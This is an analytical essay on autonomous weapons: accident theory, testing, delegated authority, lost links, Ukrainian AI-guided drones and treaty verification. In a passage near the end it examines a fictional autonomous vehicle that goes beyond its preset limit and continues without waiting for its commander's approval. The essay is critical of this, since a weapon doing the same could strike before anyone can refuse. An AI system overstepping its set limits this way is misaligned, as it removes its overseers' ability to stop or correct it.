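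The operators had the authority, training and controls to act, but they did not know the reactor's true state. Some of their actions made matters worse, but Scharre refuses to call this human error because they could not have known better. Commanders supervising an autonomous weapon from far away would be in the same position if their displays were wrong, whatever their rank. Both of the valves that failed were part of safety equipment, which suggests that safeguards can also add interactions that people have to understand.

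Perrow's theory fits some weapons better than others. Scharre thinks that people may be able to manage the risks of extremely simple autonomous weapons by using them only in limited, controlled settings. A network that connects radars, drones and launchers can behave in far more ways that its operators don't expect. Perrow also accepted that people can sometimes change a system's properties, and thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. However, his theory is awkward to use as evidence because it doesn't give an accident rate. Ten years without an accident would neither refute it nor be much of a guide to the next ten.

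In war, an enemy wants the weapon to fail, whereas everyone at Three Mile Island wanted the reactor to run safely. The enemy may break into the weapon's software, feed it false signals, or learn how it behaves and lead it into a mistake. Conditions that would arise by chance only once in many years may then occur on the day when they do most harm. Rival weapons may also react to each other in ways that neither side has tested. Making a weapon's behaviour predictable to its operator also makes it easier for an enemy to exploit. Scharre thinks people have some natural resistance to being tricked. A soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a ruse, while a weapon follows its program.

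### Small chances and many uses

A little arithmetic shows why a low failure rate may give false comfort. Let *p* be the chance of a serious mistake in one use of a weapon and *n* the number of uses. The chance that a single use goes well is 1 − *p*. If the uses are independent of one another, the chance that all of them go well is (1 − *p*)^*n*, and the chance of at least one mistake is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

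If a weapon fails on average once in 10,000 uses, the chance of at least one failure is about 10 percent over 1,000 uses, about 63 percent over 10,000, and nearly 100 percent over 100,000. Making the weapon ten times more reliable would reduce the chance over 10,000 uses to about 10 percent. If the army then used it ten times as often, the chance would return to about 63 percent.

A "use" here means any occasion on which the weapon could attack the wrong target, and there are many more of these than launches. An official review of the Patriot's 2003 campaign put its possible encounters with friendly aircraft in the millions. At one mistake per 10,000 encounters, a million encounters would produce about a hundred mistakes. Scharre worries that policymakers who hear of a 99.99 percent safety rate will not work out how many mistakes it implies.

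The true value of *p* may be unknown. After the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, the physicist Richard Feynman found that NASA's estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle ranged from about 1 in 100, among working engineers, to 1 in 100,000, among management. NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, fewer than 100 missions later, which favours the engineers' estimates. This case is discouraging for anyone who relies on central control, because the people at the top misjudged the risk more than the engineers did.

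The formula also assumes that mistakes happen independently, which is not true of weapons that share software. If each of 50 weapons has a 1 percent chance of failing on any given day and they fail independently, the force loses control of one weapon every two days on average and practically never of all 50 together. If they all have the same fault and the same conditions trigger it, all 50 fail together on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an army can cope with scattered failures and a supervisor can deal with them one at a time, while 50 at once may look to the other side like an offensive.

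Scharre contrasts human error, which varies from person to person, with the errors of autonomous weapons, which identical systems share. A false alert order sent to about thirty Soviet command centres in the 1970s supports this, since all but one recognised the mistake. Thirty copies of one program would probably all have responded the same way. Shared training and habits can also lead people into the same error, so the difference is one of degree.

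### Carrier decks and submarines

Other researchers reply that some organisations, which scholars call *high-reliability organisations*, run dangerous and complicated systems with remarkably few accidents. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts granted in *Aircraft Carrier Flight Operations at Sea* that the idea of normal accidents seemed well grounded in experience and theory. Yet they had found a small group of organisations that came close to their ideal of zero error. They were studying the managers of an electricity grid, air traffic controllers and flight operations crews on American aircraft carriers. Of the three, they thought the carrier crews operated closest to the limit.

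According to *Machine Failing* (2024), research in this tradition stresses deferring to expertise, learning from failures and being able to centralise or decentralise authority as the situation requires. *Organizing for Reliability* describes different authority structures for normal, high-tempo and emergency periods. This reply therefore defends good organisation more than centralised control. If the safest organisations let authority pass to whoever knows most at the moment, requiring permission from a distant headquarters could make a force less reliable.

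Between 1915 and 1963 the US Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat, about one every three years. After the last of these, the Thresher, it set up a programme called SUBSAFE, which checks design, materials, construction and testing. Over the next 40 years it lost only one more, the Scorpion, which did not have SUBSAFE certification. At the old rate, it would have lost about thirteen in that time, according to figures an admiral gave Congress in 2003.

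This strong record is hard to dismiss, and it shows that accidents described as "inevitable" can still be very rare. Scharre questions whether other forces could copy it. Soviet and Russian submarines have had far more accidents, and many countries with uneven standards may acquire autonomous weapons. A submarine crew's lives also depend on every weld, whereas the operators of a cheap drone do not risk their lives if it is badly built. Even forces that handle nuclear weapons have had serious lapses. In 2007 an American bomber crew unknowingly flew six nuclear weapons between two bases, and nobody noticed them until the next day.

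*High reliability organizations* (2019) asks whether any arrangements reduce accidents consistently or whether the ideal is "more chimera than reality". *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability*, a paper from systems-safety researchers at MIT, finds fault with both schools. It credits Perrow's school with recognising the difficulties but calls it unnecessarily pessimistic about dealing with them. The two schools contradict each other less than they seem to. A careful organisation can make *p* very small, as the submarine programme apparently did, but cheap weapons raise *n*, and a fault in shared software can cause accidents for many careful crews at once. *Machine Failing* also considers the scope of both theories a drawback for military systems that depend heavily on software, and traces accidents to flaws in how forces buy systems and develop their code. These mistakes may be made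 years before an operator uses the system.

### People and machines together

Scharre wants armed forces to divide the work between machines and people, and he illustrates this with an attack during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. On 17 April 1999 an American jet launched a weapon at a suspected radar in Serbia, and an officer aboard the jet steered it using an infrared sensor in the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact the picture cleared and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field.

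The officer guided the weapon, judged whether the attack was justified and stood ready to call it off. Scharre expects machines to become better than people at guiding weapons, but he would leave the other two tasks to humans. The land-based C-RAM system already divides the work roughly this way. Its software tracks the incoming round, aims the gun and marks out sectors around friendly aircraft where it must not fire. A person then checks that the target is a rocket or mortar shell and that the zone is clear, and presses a button. In Perrow's terms, the person loosens the coupling, because one mistake does not lead directly to the next.

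Human supervision can prevent accidents only when there is time to intervene. Scharre based his model on chess, where teams of humans and computers had beaten either alone, but he noted that in very fast games the human added nothing and might introduce errors. He expected this to become true of slower games as computers improved. Massed missile attacks also leave too little time, which is why the Phalanx has an automatic mode. A crew beside such a weapon can at least disable it by hand, but a remote supervisor has to stop it through software, and a single fault or intrusion might both make it fire when it should not and block the order to stop.

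His remedy also differs from the centralised control that governments usually promise. In the invented example, somebody protects the lorries by seeing the first mistake in time to prevent a second. Having a general authorise the mission that morning does not help anyone stop the weapon sooner, and a rule that only the general may halt it would cause further delay.

### Testing weapons that learn

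Forces that cannot rely on correcting a weapon's errors have more need to predict its behaviour, which they do largely by testing. Machine learning makes this harder because the software learns from examples how to recognise a tank, and even its designers may not be able to say what rules it uses. Scharre cites a 2015 experiment in which image classifiers mistook patterns that look to people like static or wavy lines for animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence. Those classifiers are long out of date, but testing is still difficult. *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the Pentagon office that oversees tests during development, acknowledges that comprehensive testing has become challenging for many AI components and that methods for assessing them are still emerging.

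To be 95 percent confident that a weapon fails less than once in 10,000 uses, testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also resemble the conditions in which the weapon will be used. If engineers retrain the software, the earlier results may no longer apply. An enemy makes the trials even less representative, because testers can harden a system only against risks they know about, as Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out.

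Simulation is the obvious way to run so many trials. The Pentagon's independent testing office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), acknowledged in its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) that live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and that simulations need continuous checking against physical tests. The chapter *Test and Evaluation Resources* reports that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can develop validated, detailed models. Recent electronic-warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated. The office wants a credible simulated range for autonomous systems, and more staff who can measure the performance and risk of those that use AI.

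In February 2025 the Pentagon published its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). But in May Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its operational testing office, DOT&E, cut from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, as Defense News reported in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The cuts eliminated the directorate that covered emerging technologies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, recorded a partial recovery to 45 posts by January 2026 in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes DOT&E oversaw fell from 265 to 173 in a year, partly because some had finished testing or ended. In February 2026 the office oversaw only 15 of about 110 efforts on a fast-track route to the field.

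GAO's auditors concluded that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. They examined weapons of every kind, not just autonomous ones, and identified a risk without confirming a case. Hegseth openly defended the trade-off in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." He meant that troops are safer with an imperfect weapon now than with a better one that arrives too late.

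A force can also learn things from early fielding that it would not learn on a test range. DOT&E plans to use data from the first operational use of new systems and to build diagnostics into their software, much as a high-reliability organisation learns from near misses. When weapons share software, one update can fix every copy. But someone has to find the fault first, and if it appears in all 50 weapons at about the same time, the damage will be done before the fix arrives.

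## The case for delegated authority, and what happens when links fail

Asking headquarters for permission takes time even when every part of the system works. Suppose a drone crew spots a lorry full of ammunition and has to ask before attacking it. Battalion, brigade and headquarters each take two minutes to review the request, and the reply takes another minute. In those seven minutes, a lorry driving at 40 kilometres an hour travels more than four and a half kilometres.

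The delay grows as the fighting gets heavier. A headquarters that can judge 60 requests an hour but receives 75 falls behind by 15 every hour. After four hours it has 60 requests waiting, and the next crew to ask will wait an hour for a reply. Crews who expect that delay will either stop attacking or attack without asking for approval.

Headquarters may also know less about the target than the crew does. A crew that has watched a village for a week may know which lorry brings the bread, while an officer 50 kilometres away sees a few seconds of video. But the crew may not know that a neutral country's aid convoy is due on the same road, or that diplomats have just agreed a ceasefire. Delegation makes most sense for decisions that depend on local facts. For example, an army can let the crew decide whether a lorry is a target and still forbid every attack within ten kilometres of a border.

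### Mission command

Armies divided decisions this way long before they had drones. Under *mission command*, a senior officer states what a force must achieve and why, sets limits, and leaves the means to subordinates. Simonetti and Tripodi (2020), in *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, trace the idea to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke, who wanted commanders on a vast battlefield to follow general directives rather than detailed orders. The German army called its version *Auftragstaktik* and expected even junior leaders to use their own judgement.

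The method depends on the *commander's intent*, a short statement of the purpose of an operation and the result it should produce. Suppose a colonel orders a platoon to defend a hill, and the enemy's tanks drive round it and cross the river at a ford. The platoon has obeyed the order but did not stop the tanks. If the colonel has also said that no tanks must cross before dawn, because a field hospital is moving out, the lieutenant can leave the hill and block the ford without asking, even if the colonel did not know the ford was there.

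Modern communications make it easier to abandon delegated authority. Simonetti and Tripodi argue that a commander who can see and talk to almost every unit may stop guiding subordinates and start directing each unit's movements. They fear that political leaders and top commanders will bypass both their own staffs and the officers on the ground. If they are right, some centralisation happens because the technology allows it, whether or not it improves safety.

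### From human control to human command

Some military writers want to treat autonomous machines as subordinates of this kind. In *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael (2020), a US Air Force major, recommended mission command as a framework for using such weapons. Michael noted that American policy requires "appropriate" human judgement but doesn't clearly define it, and that the right amount of control becomes even less clear when an enemy can disrupt communications.

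Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose replacing "meaningful human control". They understand control as direct oversight by an operator who can intervene, and object that it requires a communications link that an enemy can attack and sacrifices the speed for which armies want autonomous machines. Under *meaningful human command*, a commander would give the machine an intent, limits, and conditions under which it must report back. The machine would work out how to carry out the task and could pass parts of it to other machines.

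Hepworth and colleagues credit the term to a 2023 paper by S. K. Devitt, who borrowed the idea from medical advance directives, in which patients state beforehand what treatment they want if they become unable to answer. A commander would similarly write down what a system may do in a range of situations. Devitt's version requires less of the machine, which follows instructions for listed cases, whereas Hepworth and colleagues want it to act on a purpose in cases nobody listed.

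Replacing "control" with "command" would matter in the treaty talks, because an officer can be in command of a weapon and responsible for it without being able to stop it. The Geneva draft that Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt in September includes oversight by a "responsible chain of command" as one component of human control and judgement, so command cannot replace control. Stop Killer Robots told the same talks in March, in its *Statement on Box V* (2026), that responsibility means something only if people have meaningful control over the weapons.

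Hepworth and colleagues reply that militaries already assign responsibility through command, and that a machine's deployment always results from a chain of human decisions. But they would also secure accountability across the whole unit, through its procedures and training. That could make it harder to establish which officer answers for a particular strike.

### Permission in degrees

Air-defence forces have long delegated authority in steps. In the American and NATO system, a senior commander sets one of three *weapons control statuses* for an area or a unit:

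- Under *weapons hold*, a crew may fire only in self-defence or on a direct order.
- Under *weapons tight*, it may also fire at aircraft that it has identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at any aircraft that it has not identified as friendly.

Headquarters can let a crew decide when to fire while still setting how sure the crew must be of an aircraft's identity. Under weapons free, a crew may shoot down an aircraft it cannot identify, such as an airliner with a broken transponder. The same airliner should be safe under weapons tight. Headquarters can order weapons free over an empty stretch of sea and weapons hold along an air corridor, and it can change either order by radio.

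This arrangement has two weaknesses. Under weapons tight, a crew or a program that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile will still fire. Permission can also go out of date. If a battery loses its radio while on weapons free, and headquarters then orders weapons tight because friendly aircraft are returning, the battery won't receive the order and may fire at them. Standing orders therefore must specify whether a unit that loses contact keeps its last status or moves to a stricter one.

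A commander can also limit the area and time in which an autonomous weapon operates, the kinds of target it can attack and the number of attacks it can make. Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* treats such limits as a form of human control that can achieve more than a last-minute intervention. In its account, operators may have the least control of anyone involved, because they are tired, overloaded or too slow to keep up with the machine.

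Time limits matter because information about the target area goes out of date. A bus travelling at 40 kilometres an hour covers about 13 kilometres in 20 minutes, so a bus full of civilians may enter an area that had none at launch before the munition has finished searching it. Just Security acknowledges that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform or how its surroundings will change.

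Limiting the number of attacks caps the harm. In the earlier example of 50 weapons with faulty software, allowing each weapon one attack would have kept the damage to at most 50 lorries, instead of 150. Requiring a person to approve every shot gave the same cap, but only with a working link. The drawback of the limit is that a weapon that is working perfectly also has to stop after one attack.

Such a limit is harder to enforce on a swarm, a group of drones that coordinate among themselves. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, finds that militaries are moving towards less centralised and less direct command of swarms. A swarm's behaviour arises from many small interactions between its members, so a commander cannot fully predict it from each drone's rules. If a swarm of 50 drones has permission for a total of ten attacks, each drone has to tell the others when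 it attacks. If jamming cuts the links between them as well, none of them can keep count. A cautious commander could instead arm only ten of the drones.

### When nobody can reach the weapon

Radio links fail because of hills, faulty equipment, and jamming by the enemy or sometimes by one's own side. A weapon will do something when that happens, even if nobody has planned for it. A small drone whose pilot loses contact comes down somewhere nobody chose, because it either falls to the ground or keeps flying straight on, according to Reuters' *Ukraine rushes to create AI-enabled war drones* (2024).

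Designers can instead program the weapon to return if it loses contact. Whoever chose that setting decided before launch that it was better not to attack than to attack out of contact, so headquarters keeps its veto. But the enemy can then send weapons home by cutting their links, and a drone flying back may reveal where its crew is.

A weapon programmed to wait when it loses its link will circle until contact returns. This leaves the decision with the person who would normally make it, provided the link recovers before the fuel or battery runs out. If it doesn't, the weapon follows another preset rule, and whoever wrote that rule has made the decision. A small battery-powered drone may run out of power within minutes.

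A weapon that loses its link can also disarm itself. An engineer or commander usually makes this choice in advance, but governments have occasionally made it by treaty. The Hague Convention of 1907 on submarine mines prohibited drifting contact mines unless they became harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. It also prohibited torpedoes that stayed dangerous after missing their target. Disarming protects bystanders better than any other response, but it lets an enemy disable the weapon by cutting the link.

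If a weapon continues its attack after its link fails, it matters whether a person had already chosen the specific target. A pilot who locked a drone onto a particular tank made that decision seconds earlier, and the software only carries it out. If a munition is still searching, the last human decision was made perhaps an hour before, when an officer approved the area and the type of target. The software then picks a vehicle that no person has looked at.

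Each of these settings determines what a weapon does when it receives no signal. A weapon that needs a signal before it may attack will hold fire, while one that attacks unless somebody calls it off will go ahead. This is Feaver's always/never dilemma on a small scale. Under either rule, an enemy can choose when the default takes effect by jamming the link.

### Jamming and terminal guidance in Ukraine

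The war in Ukraine has made lost links an everyday problem. Both sides attack with FPV (first-person view) drones, small aircraft that a pilot steers by watching video from an onboard camera. Max Makarchuk, then the AI lead at Brave1, a Ukrainian government defence technology programme, told Reuters in July 2024 that his colleagues were already planning for a front line with no connection between pilot and drone.

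Their answer was *terminal guidance*, software that flies the last part of the route. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from a Washington research institute based on dozens of interviews, describes a widely used system called VGI-9:

1. Before the flight, the crew enters a PIN code that switches on the targeting function. Without the code, an enemy who captures the drone cannot use that function.
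2. The pilot flies the drone to the area by video. If jamming interferes on the way, the pilot can set the drone to hold its height, speed and direction until it has passed through.
3. The pilot finds a target and locks the system onto it.
4. The onboard software flies the drone into the target. If the link still works, the pilot can make small corrections.

Such a drone is semi-autonomous under the American definition, because a person selected the target. The software guides it for only the last 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Breaking Defense (2025). At 100 kilometres an hour, that takes about 4 to 36 seconds. If the link has failed and an ambulance stops beside the target in that time, nobody can call off the attack, although a person saw the target only shortly before.

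People often claim that this achieves a hit rate of around 80 percent. The number goes back at least to the Reuters article, in which Makarchuk predicted it. He estimated that most FPV units were then hitting 30 to 50 percent of their targets, and that new pilots might hit as few as 10 percent. That November, The Christian Science Monitor was still reporting 80 percent as a prediction.

By March 2025, the number was being reported as a result. CSIS wrote that autonomous navigation raised success rates from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, citing agreement among interviewees from several military organisations and companies. That October, DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) reported a rise from 20 to 80 percent, based on one brigade's preliminary data on a module made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

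Agreement among interviewees is weaker evidence than a record of flights, especially when some of them sell the product. The size of the improvement also depends on the starting point. CSIS gives highly skilled pilots a success rate of 30 to 50 percent, so 80 percent would be 1.6 to 2.7 times their rate, well short of the fourfold gain in the brigade's data. The success rate also depends on which flights people count. If four drones in ten fail before they can lock on, and 80 percent of the others hit, the rate per launch is only 48 percent. The guidance probably does help a good deal, since it removes the need for a link where jamming is worst, but 80 percent is not a measured average.

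AI guidance has spread quickly from a small base. Ukraine contracted for nearly two million drones in 2024, and Breaking Defense reported that only 10,000, about 0.5%, definitely used it. Trench Art, a journalist's newsletter, has since described widespread adoption. In July 2026, RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, judged that Russian jamming had failed to keep pace and that the new guidance made drones immune to jamming.

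A drone that is immune to jamming can still miss its target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* describes a Russian Lancet-3, a loitering munition, that turned away from an armoured vehicle and struck a pile of debris. Reports conflict on whether AI drones can hit moving targets. Manufacturers told CSIS that VGI-9 could hit vehicles travelling at up to 80 kilometres an hour, but Euromaidan Press reported that Ukraine's AI drones could not yet hit moving trucks.

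The Lancet's mistake also complicates the claim that the pilot has made the decision. The pilot chose the vehicle, but the lock slipped onto debris. If it had slipped onto a civilian car instead, the software would have destroyed a target that no person had selected. With a working link, the pilot might have noticed and steered away.

Evidence from the war so far supports letting drones steer themselves at the end of a flight more than it supports letting them choose targets. CSIS found that people in the Ukrainian forces still decided whom to attack, and that their drones did not usually find, select and attack targets independently. But ZIR System, a Ukrainian firm, already sells software that detects soldiers, lorries and tanks by itself, and is working towards a drone that can find and attack targets within a set zone without any communication. The camera and computer might hardly change,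 but the decision to attack would pass from a pilot who had seen a particular lorry to a planner who had drawn a zone on a map.

### The command post as a target

Links can also fail because the enemy attacks the people in control. Reuters reported that drone pilots near the front were priority targets for enemy fire, although each pilot flies only a few drones at most. A headquarters that must authorise the use of a thousand munitions is a much more valuable target, because one successful strike on it could stop them all. The more decisions an army moves there, the more reason the enemy has to attack it. The headquarters' radio traffic, vehicles and visitors may also give away its position.

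The American-led coalition exploited this kind of weakness in January 1991, when it opened its air war against Iraq partly by striking the headquarters and communications of a heavily centralised air-defence network. Many Iraqi missile batteries had depended on the network for warning and coordination, and they fought much less effectively on their own.

An army can protect its command post by burying it, keeping it moving or preparing a second one. It can also give subordinates authority in advance, which gives an enemy less reason to destroy the post. Governments have delegated authority even over nuclear weapons. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower approved instructions that allowed certain senior commanders to use them if an attack prevented them from reaching him in time. The Soviet Perimeter system would have passed authority to officers in a bunker under similar conditions.

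If units receive authority only when they lose contact with headquarters, leaders keep control for as long as they can exercise it. But a unit that loses contact cannot easily tell whether a missile has destroyed headquarters or a generator has failed. Suppose an army has 200 drone units, and each loses contact for ten minutes once a month for ordinary reasons. A rule that releases authority after ten minutes of silence would then take effect six or seven times a day without any attack on headquarters. Perimeter's procedure reduced this danger by also requiring signs of nuclear explosions. Drone units at war have no equally clear signal, because explosions are common in battle.

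Leaders who fear an attack on their headquarters have the most reason to delegate during a crisis, when a single unauthorised attack could start the war they hope to avoid. To withdraw that authority later, they need working communication links. Any unit they cannot reach will keep operating under its original permission to fire.

### Orders with nobody to ask

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional rescue. A commander tells an uncrewed ground vehicle to take a wounded soldier to hospital along a partly hidden route. The vehicle is to put concealment before speed. If a detour would add more than 5 percent to the journey, it is to notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, detects that its message has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. The commander receives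 the message when the vehicle is partway round and approves.

They present this as mission command working as it should, and for an ambulance it may be. The delay was small, the vehicle was serving the commander's purpose, and the commander could still have turned it back after the link recovered. But a weapon that exceeded its limits to reach a target might cross a border, and approval or refusal would come after the explosion. The order was also ambiguous, since it told the vehicle to notify the commander without saying whether to wait for an answer. The vehicle continued its mission without waiting, which a limit on a weapon ought to prevent.

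Their argument relies heavily on the story. An earlier assessment had given mixed answers on whether shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and initiative could apply to machines. Hepworth and colleagues change all four to a qualified yes because of what the invented vehicle does. They still answer no for mutual trust, because a machine cannot trust its commander. They also acknowledge that researchers have measured shared understanding only from the human side, and that machines' understanding is "neither measured, formalised, nor even defined".

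A lieutenant with a dead radio, like an autonomous weapon with a failed link, cannot ask for instructions. But the lieutenant has spent years in the same army as the colonel, knows the law, and can recognise a situation that the order did not cover. If the order is to destroy vehicles crossing a bridge, the colonel expects the lieutenant to spare a school bus, or a lorry whose driver is waving a white flag, without being told. With software, somebody has to write those exceptions down or trust the machine to infer them.

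Software that accepts orders in ordinary language could help before launch by repeating an order back or asking about unclear points. Hepworth and colleagues consider two-way communication essential for this reason. These checks would catch some misunderstandings, but not changes that happen after the link fails, when clarification would be most needed.

These objections apply much more to giving machines initiative than to setting limits for them. A munition that may attack one tank, inside a marked square, within 20 minutes can work without interpreting its commander's intent, and its designers can program it to disarm if anything falls outside those terms. An army that chooses such a rule has to accept that the munition will sometimes come down unused and the tank will escape.

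## The case for a binding international limit

An army that limits its munitions, or makes its drones wait for a person's approval, will fail to hit some targets that a less cautious enemy would. A government may accept this disadvantage as long as its rivals do too. Supporters of a treaty doubt that it would still accept it once a rival stopped, so they want a shared rule to back up national promises of human control.

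In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) made the case for a binding limit as an argument about military competition. Jürgen Altmann, a physicist, and Frank Sauer, a scholar of international relations, both belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics critical of such weapons. Campaigners for a ban had mostly appealed to law and ethics. Altmann and Sauer shared those concerns but asked how the weapons would affect peace between well-armed states.

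### The race to remove the delay

A remotely controlled drone responds slowly because signals between it and its operator can take up to a few seconds, and the operator needs time to think, perhaps minutes if the decision is hard. Software on board the drone avoids both delays. Altmann and Sauer expect speed to matter more than anything else in combat between uncrewed systems, so each side has a reason to remove the human operator.

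Suppose two navies have armed drones that take five seconds to fire if a person must approve the shot, and half a second if not. If both navies require approval, the fight is even and either side can call it off. If only one drops the requirement, its drones fire four and a half seconds sooner. If both drop it, the fight is even again, but neither can stop it in time. Each navy does better without the requirement whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both keep it. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A rule that binds both navies might solve this dilemma if each trusts the other to obey, but a promise by only one would not.

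In March 2016 Robert Work, then the American deputy secretary of defence, said that the United States would delegate lethal authority to machines only for tasks too fast for humans to react to, such as cyber or electronic warfare. But he added that the country might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are", and would then have to decide how to compete. His promise therefore depended on what other states did.

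Governments must also guess what their rivals are building, and Altmann and Sauer think this mix of observation and speculation speeds up the arms race. A technological lead would not last, because autonomy depends largely on software that others can copy or steal, and much of the hardware comes from civilian industry. Altmann and Sauer also fear that two opposing swarms could start a war by reacting to each other.

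The argument depends on the faster weapon being the better one. If unsupervised drones often shot down friendly aircraft, a navy would do better to keep a person supervising them whatever its rival did, and would not need a treaty to make it do so. Horowitz makes this point when he argues that armed forces want weapons that work. Altmann and Sauer accept part of it, noting that the risk of rapid friendly fire encourages militaries to keep humans involved. Their case is therefore strongest for air combat and missile defence, where seconds decide the outcome, and weaker for a munition that searches for lorries. In Ukraine, jamming has pushed armies towards autonomy more than the need for speed has, so a treaty would have to withstand that pressure too.

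### Weaker agreements

Altmann and Sauer want a legally binding treaty that forbids states to deploy or use weapons that make life-and-death decisions without human control. They regard guns such as the Phalanx as automatic forerunners of these weapons, and cite an earlier proposal by Altmann and Mark Gubrud that discusses exceptions for defence against incoming missiles. The ban would apply to a military practice, so engineers could continue to develop image recognition and self-driving cars. Their model is a 1995 protocol that bans blinding lasers but does not restrict other military and civilian lasers. It shows that a ban need not cover a whole technology. It is weaker evidence that states would agree to one, because blinding lasers had little military value, while Altmann and Sauer themselves expect autonomy to give a decisive advantage.

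Altmann and Sauer consider three alternatives and reject them all. One is a moratorium, under which states would stop developing and deploying autonomous weapons for a time while they studied the risks. Altmann and Sauer think a moratorium is unlikely and unwise, because so much of the technology has civilian uses that a state could easily undermine the agreement.

States could instead adopt a voluntary code of conduct, with stricter national reviews of whether new weapons comply with the law of war. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions already requires its parties to carry out such reviews, but few states do, and none has to share the results. Altmann and Sauer object that a code would address legal worries without slowing the competition. Two navies could each certify their fast drones as lawful and still face the dilemma.

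The last alternative is a deal among the leading military powers, such as keeping their swarms away from each other or never sending autonomous weapons against nuclear forces. This would address escalation directly, but Altmann and Sauer doubt that any state with such weapons would give up so much capability. They also object that it would not address the concerns about civilians.

Altmann and Sauer's objection to the great-power deal applies at least as strongly to their own proposal, since a complete ban would require those states to give up more. They reply that a ban might have enough advantages to be worth the effort, and that in 2017 governments were still more or less "in the same boat", with no clear division between those that had the weapons and those that did not. The chance to act before that division appears is shrinking. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating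 AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) cites activists who say that forces in a few conflict zones have already used drones that can strike targets independently, though not yet widely.

### Drones that look the same

Any of these agreements would be hard to check. A drone that needs a person's approval to fire may look identical to one that does not, and the only difference may be one checkbox in the control software. Inspectors can count or measure missiles, but they could not learn who decides to fire by counting drones. Altmann and Sauer think no state would let foreigners inspect the software that runs its weapons. Even if one did, its technicians could change the software back within minutes of the inspectors' departure.

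Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, compare verifying limits on military AI with a problem that nuclear inspectors solved. A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The two carried different warheads, so inspectors used a detector to tell them apart by the neutrons they gave off. The Soviet Union could not alter that measurement by changing a setting. Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what happens inside neural networks, but their methods do not yet give evidence that experts would generally accept.

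Fujimoto and Benz suggest that the time for AI arms control may not have come, and point to confidence-building measures as another tool, in which states tell each other more about what they are doing without agreeing to limits. Such measures might reduce some of the guesswork that drives the competition, but a state that learns its rival has removed the delay that human control adds still has the same reason to do so too.

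### The glass box

Altmann and Sauer's answer is to examine what happened after an attack instead of inspecting weapons beforehand. Every relevant weapon system would carry a "glass box", a recorder that keeps a secure account of the data passing between the weapon and its operators. They call it glass, in contrast to an aircraft's black box, because all parties would know how its hardware and software worked. The details come from Gubrud and Altmann's earlier proposal:

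1. The system records what its sensors showed and what the operator did, up to and including the commands to select and attack a target.
2. The box computes a *hash* of that record, a short code that would change if anyone altered even one frame of the video, and stores it with the time of the attack.
3. The state keeps the record itself, so it does not have to reveal its sensors or tactics to anyone.
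4. If another party to the treaty suspects illegal use, the state hands the record over in encrypted form to an international monitoring organisation, and investigators check it against the hash.

Suppose a drone sinks a patrol boat, and the boat's government claims that no human chose the target. The record shows the boat appearing on the operator's screen at 14:03:10, the operator approving the attack at 14:03:25 and the drone firing a second later. If the record's hash matches, investigators can be confident that nobody edited it after the attack. Fifteen seconds gives the operator time to decide, whereas forty approvals one second apart would suggest that the operator was clicking without looking.

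A matching hash would not prove that the operator understood the picture, or that a person gave the approval at all. If the control software generated a false approval, the box would record it just as it would a real one. Designers could require the operator to confirm each attack with a personal key, but an officer could give that key to a machine.

Some records would also be missing. A loitering munition destroys itself when it hits its target, so any data it hasn't already sent back is lost. A state could blame the gap on jamming even if there had been none, leaving investigators with a suspicion but no proof. If an attack went unnoticed, no one would ask for its records.

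The timing of the evidence matters more to the competition argument than any of these gaps. A government in a crisis wants to know whether its rival's drones will wait for human approval tomorrow. Even honest records of every past attack can't show this, because the rival might keep the unsupervised software ready and load it on the first day of a war. The glass box could deter cheating in small wars and border incidents by exposing cheaters to consequences afterwards. It would do much less to reassure a government that fears losing a major war in its opening hours. Altmann and Sauer concede that verification would not be easy, and hope that political will and more research would produce better methods.

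### What the Red Cross would ban

The ICRC supports a binding limit because it wants to protect people in war. In a statement that Anews reported in November 2026, it asked states for a binding instrument that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target humans, and restrict the development and use of all others.

The ICRC has held this position since 2021. It defines unpredictable weapons as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, which could include a weapon that keeps learning after it enters service. For weapons outside the two bans, it recommends that states limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use, and keep the weapons away from places where civilians are present. A person would also have to supervise the weapon and be able to intervene and switch it off in time.

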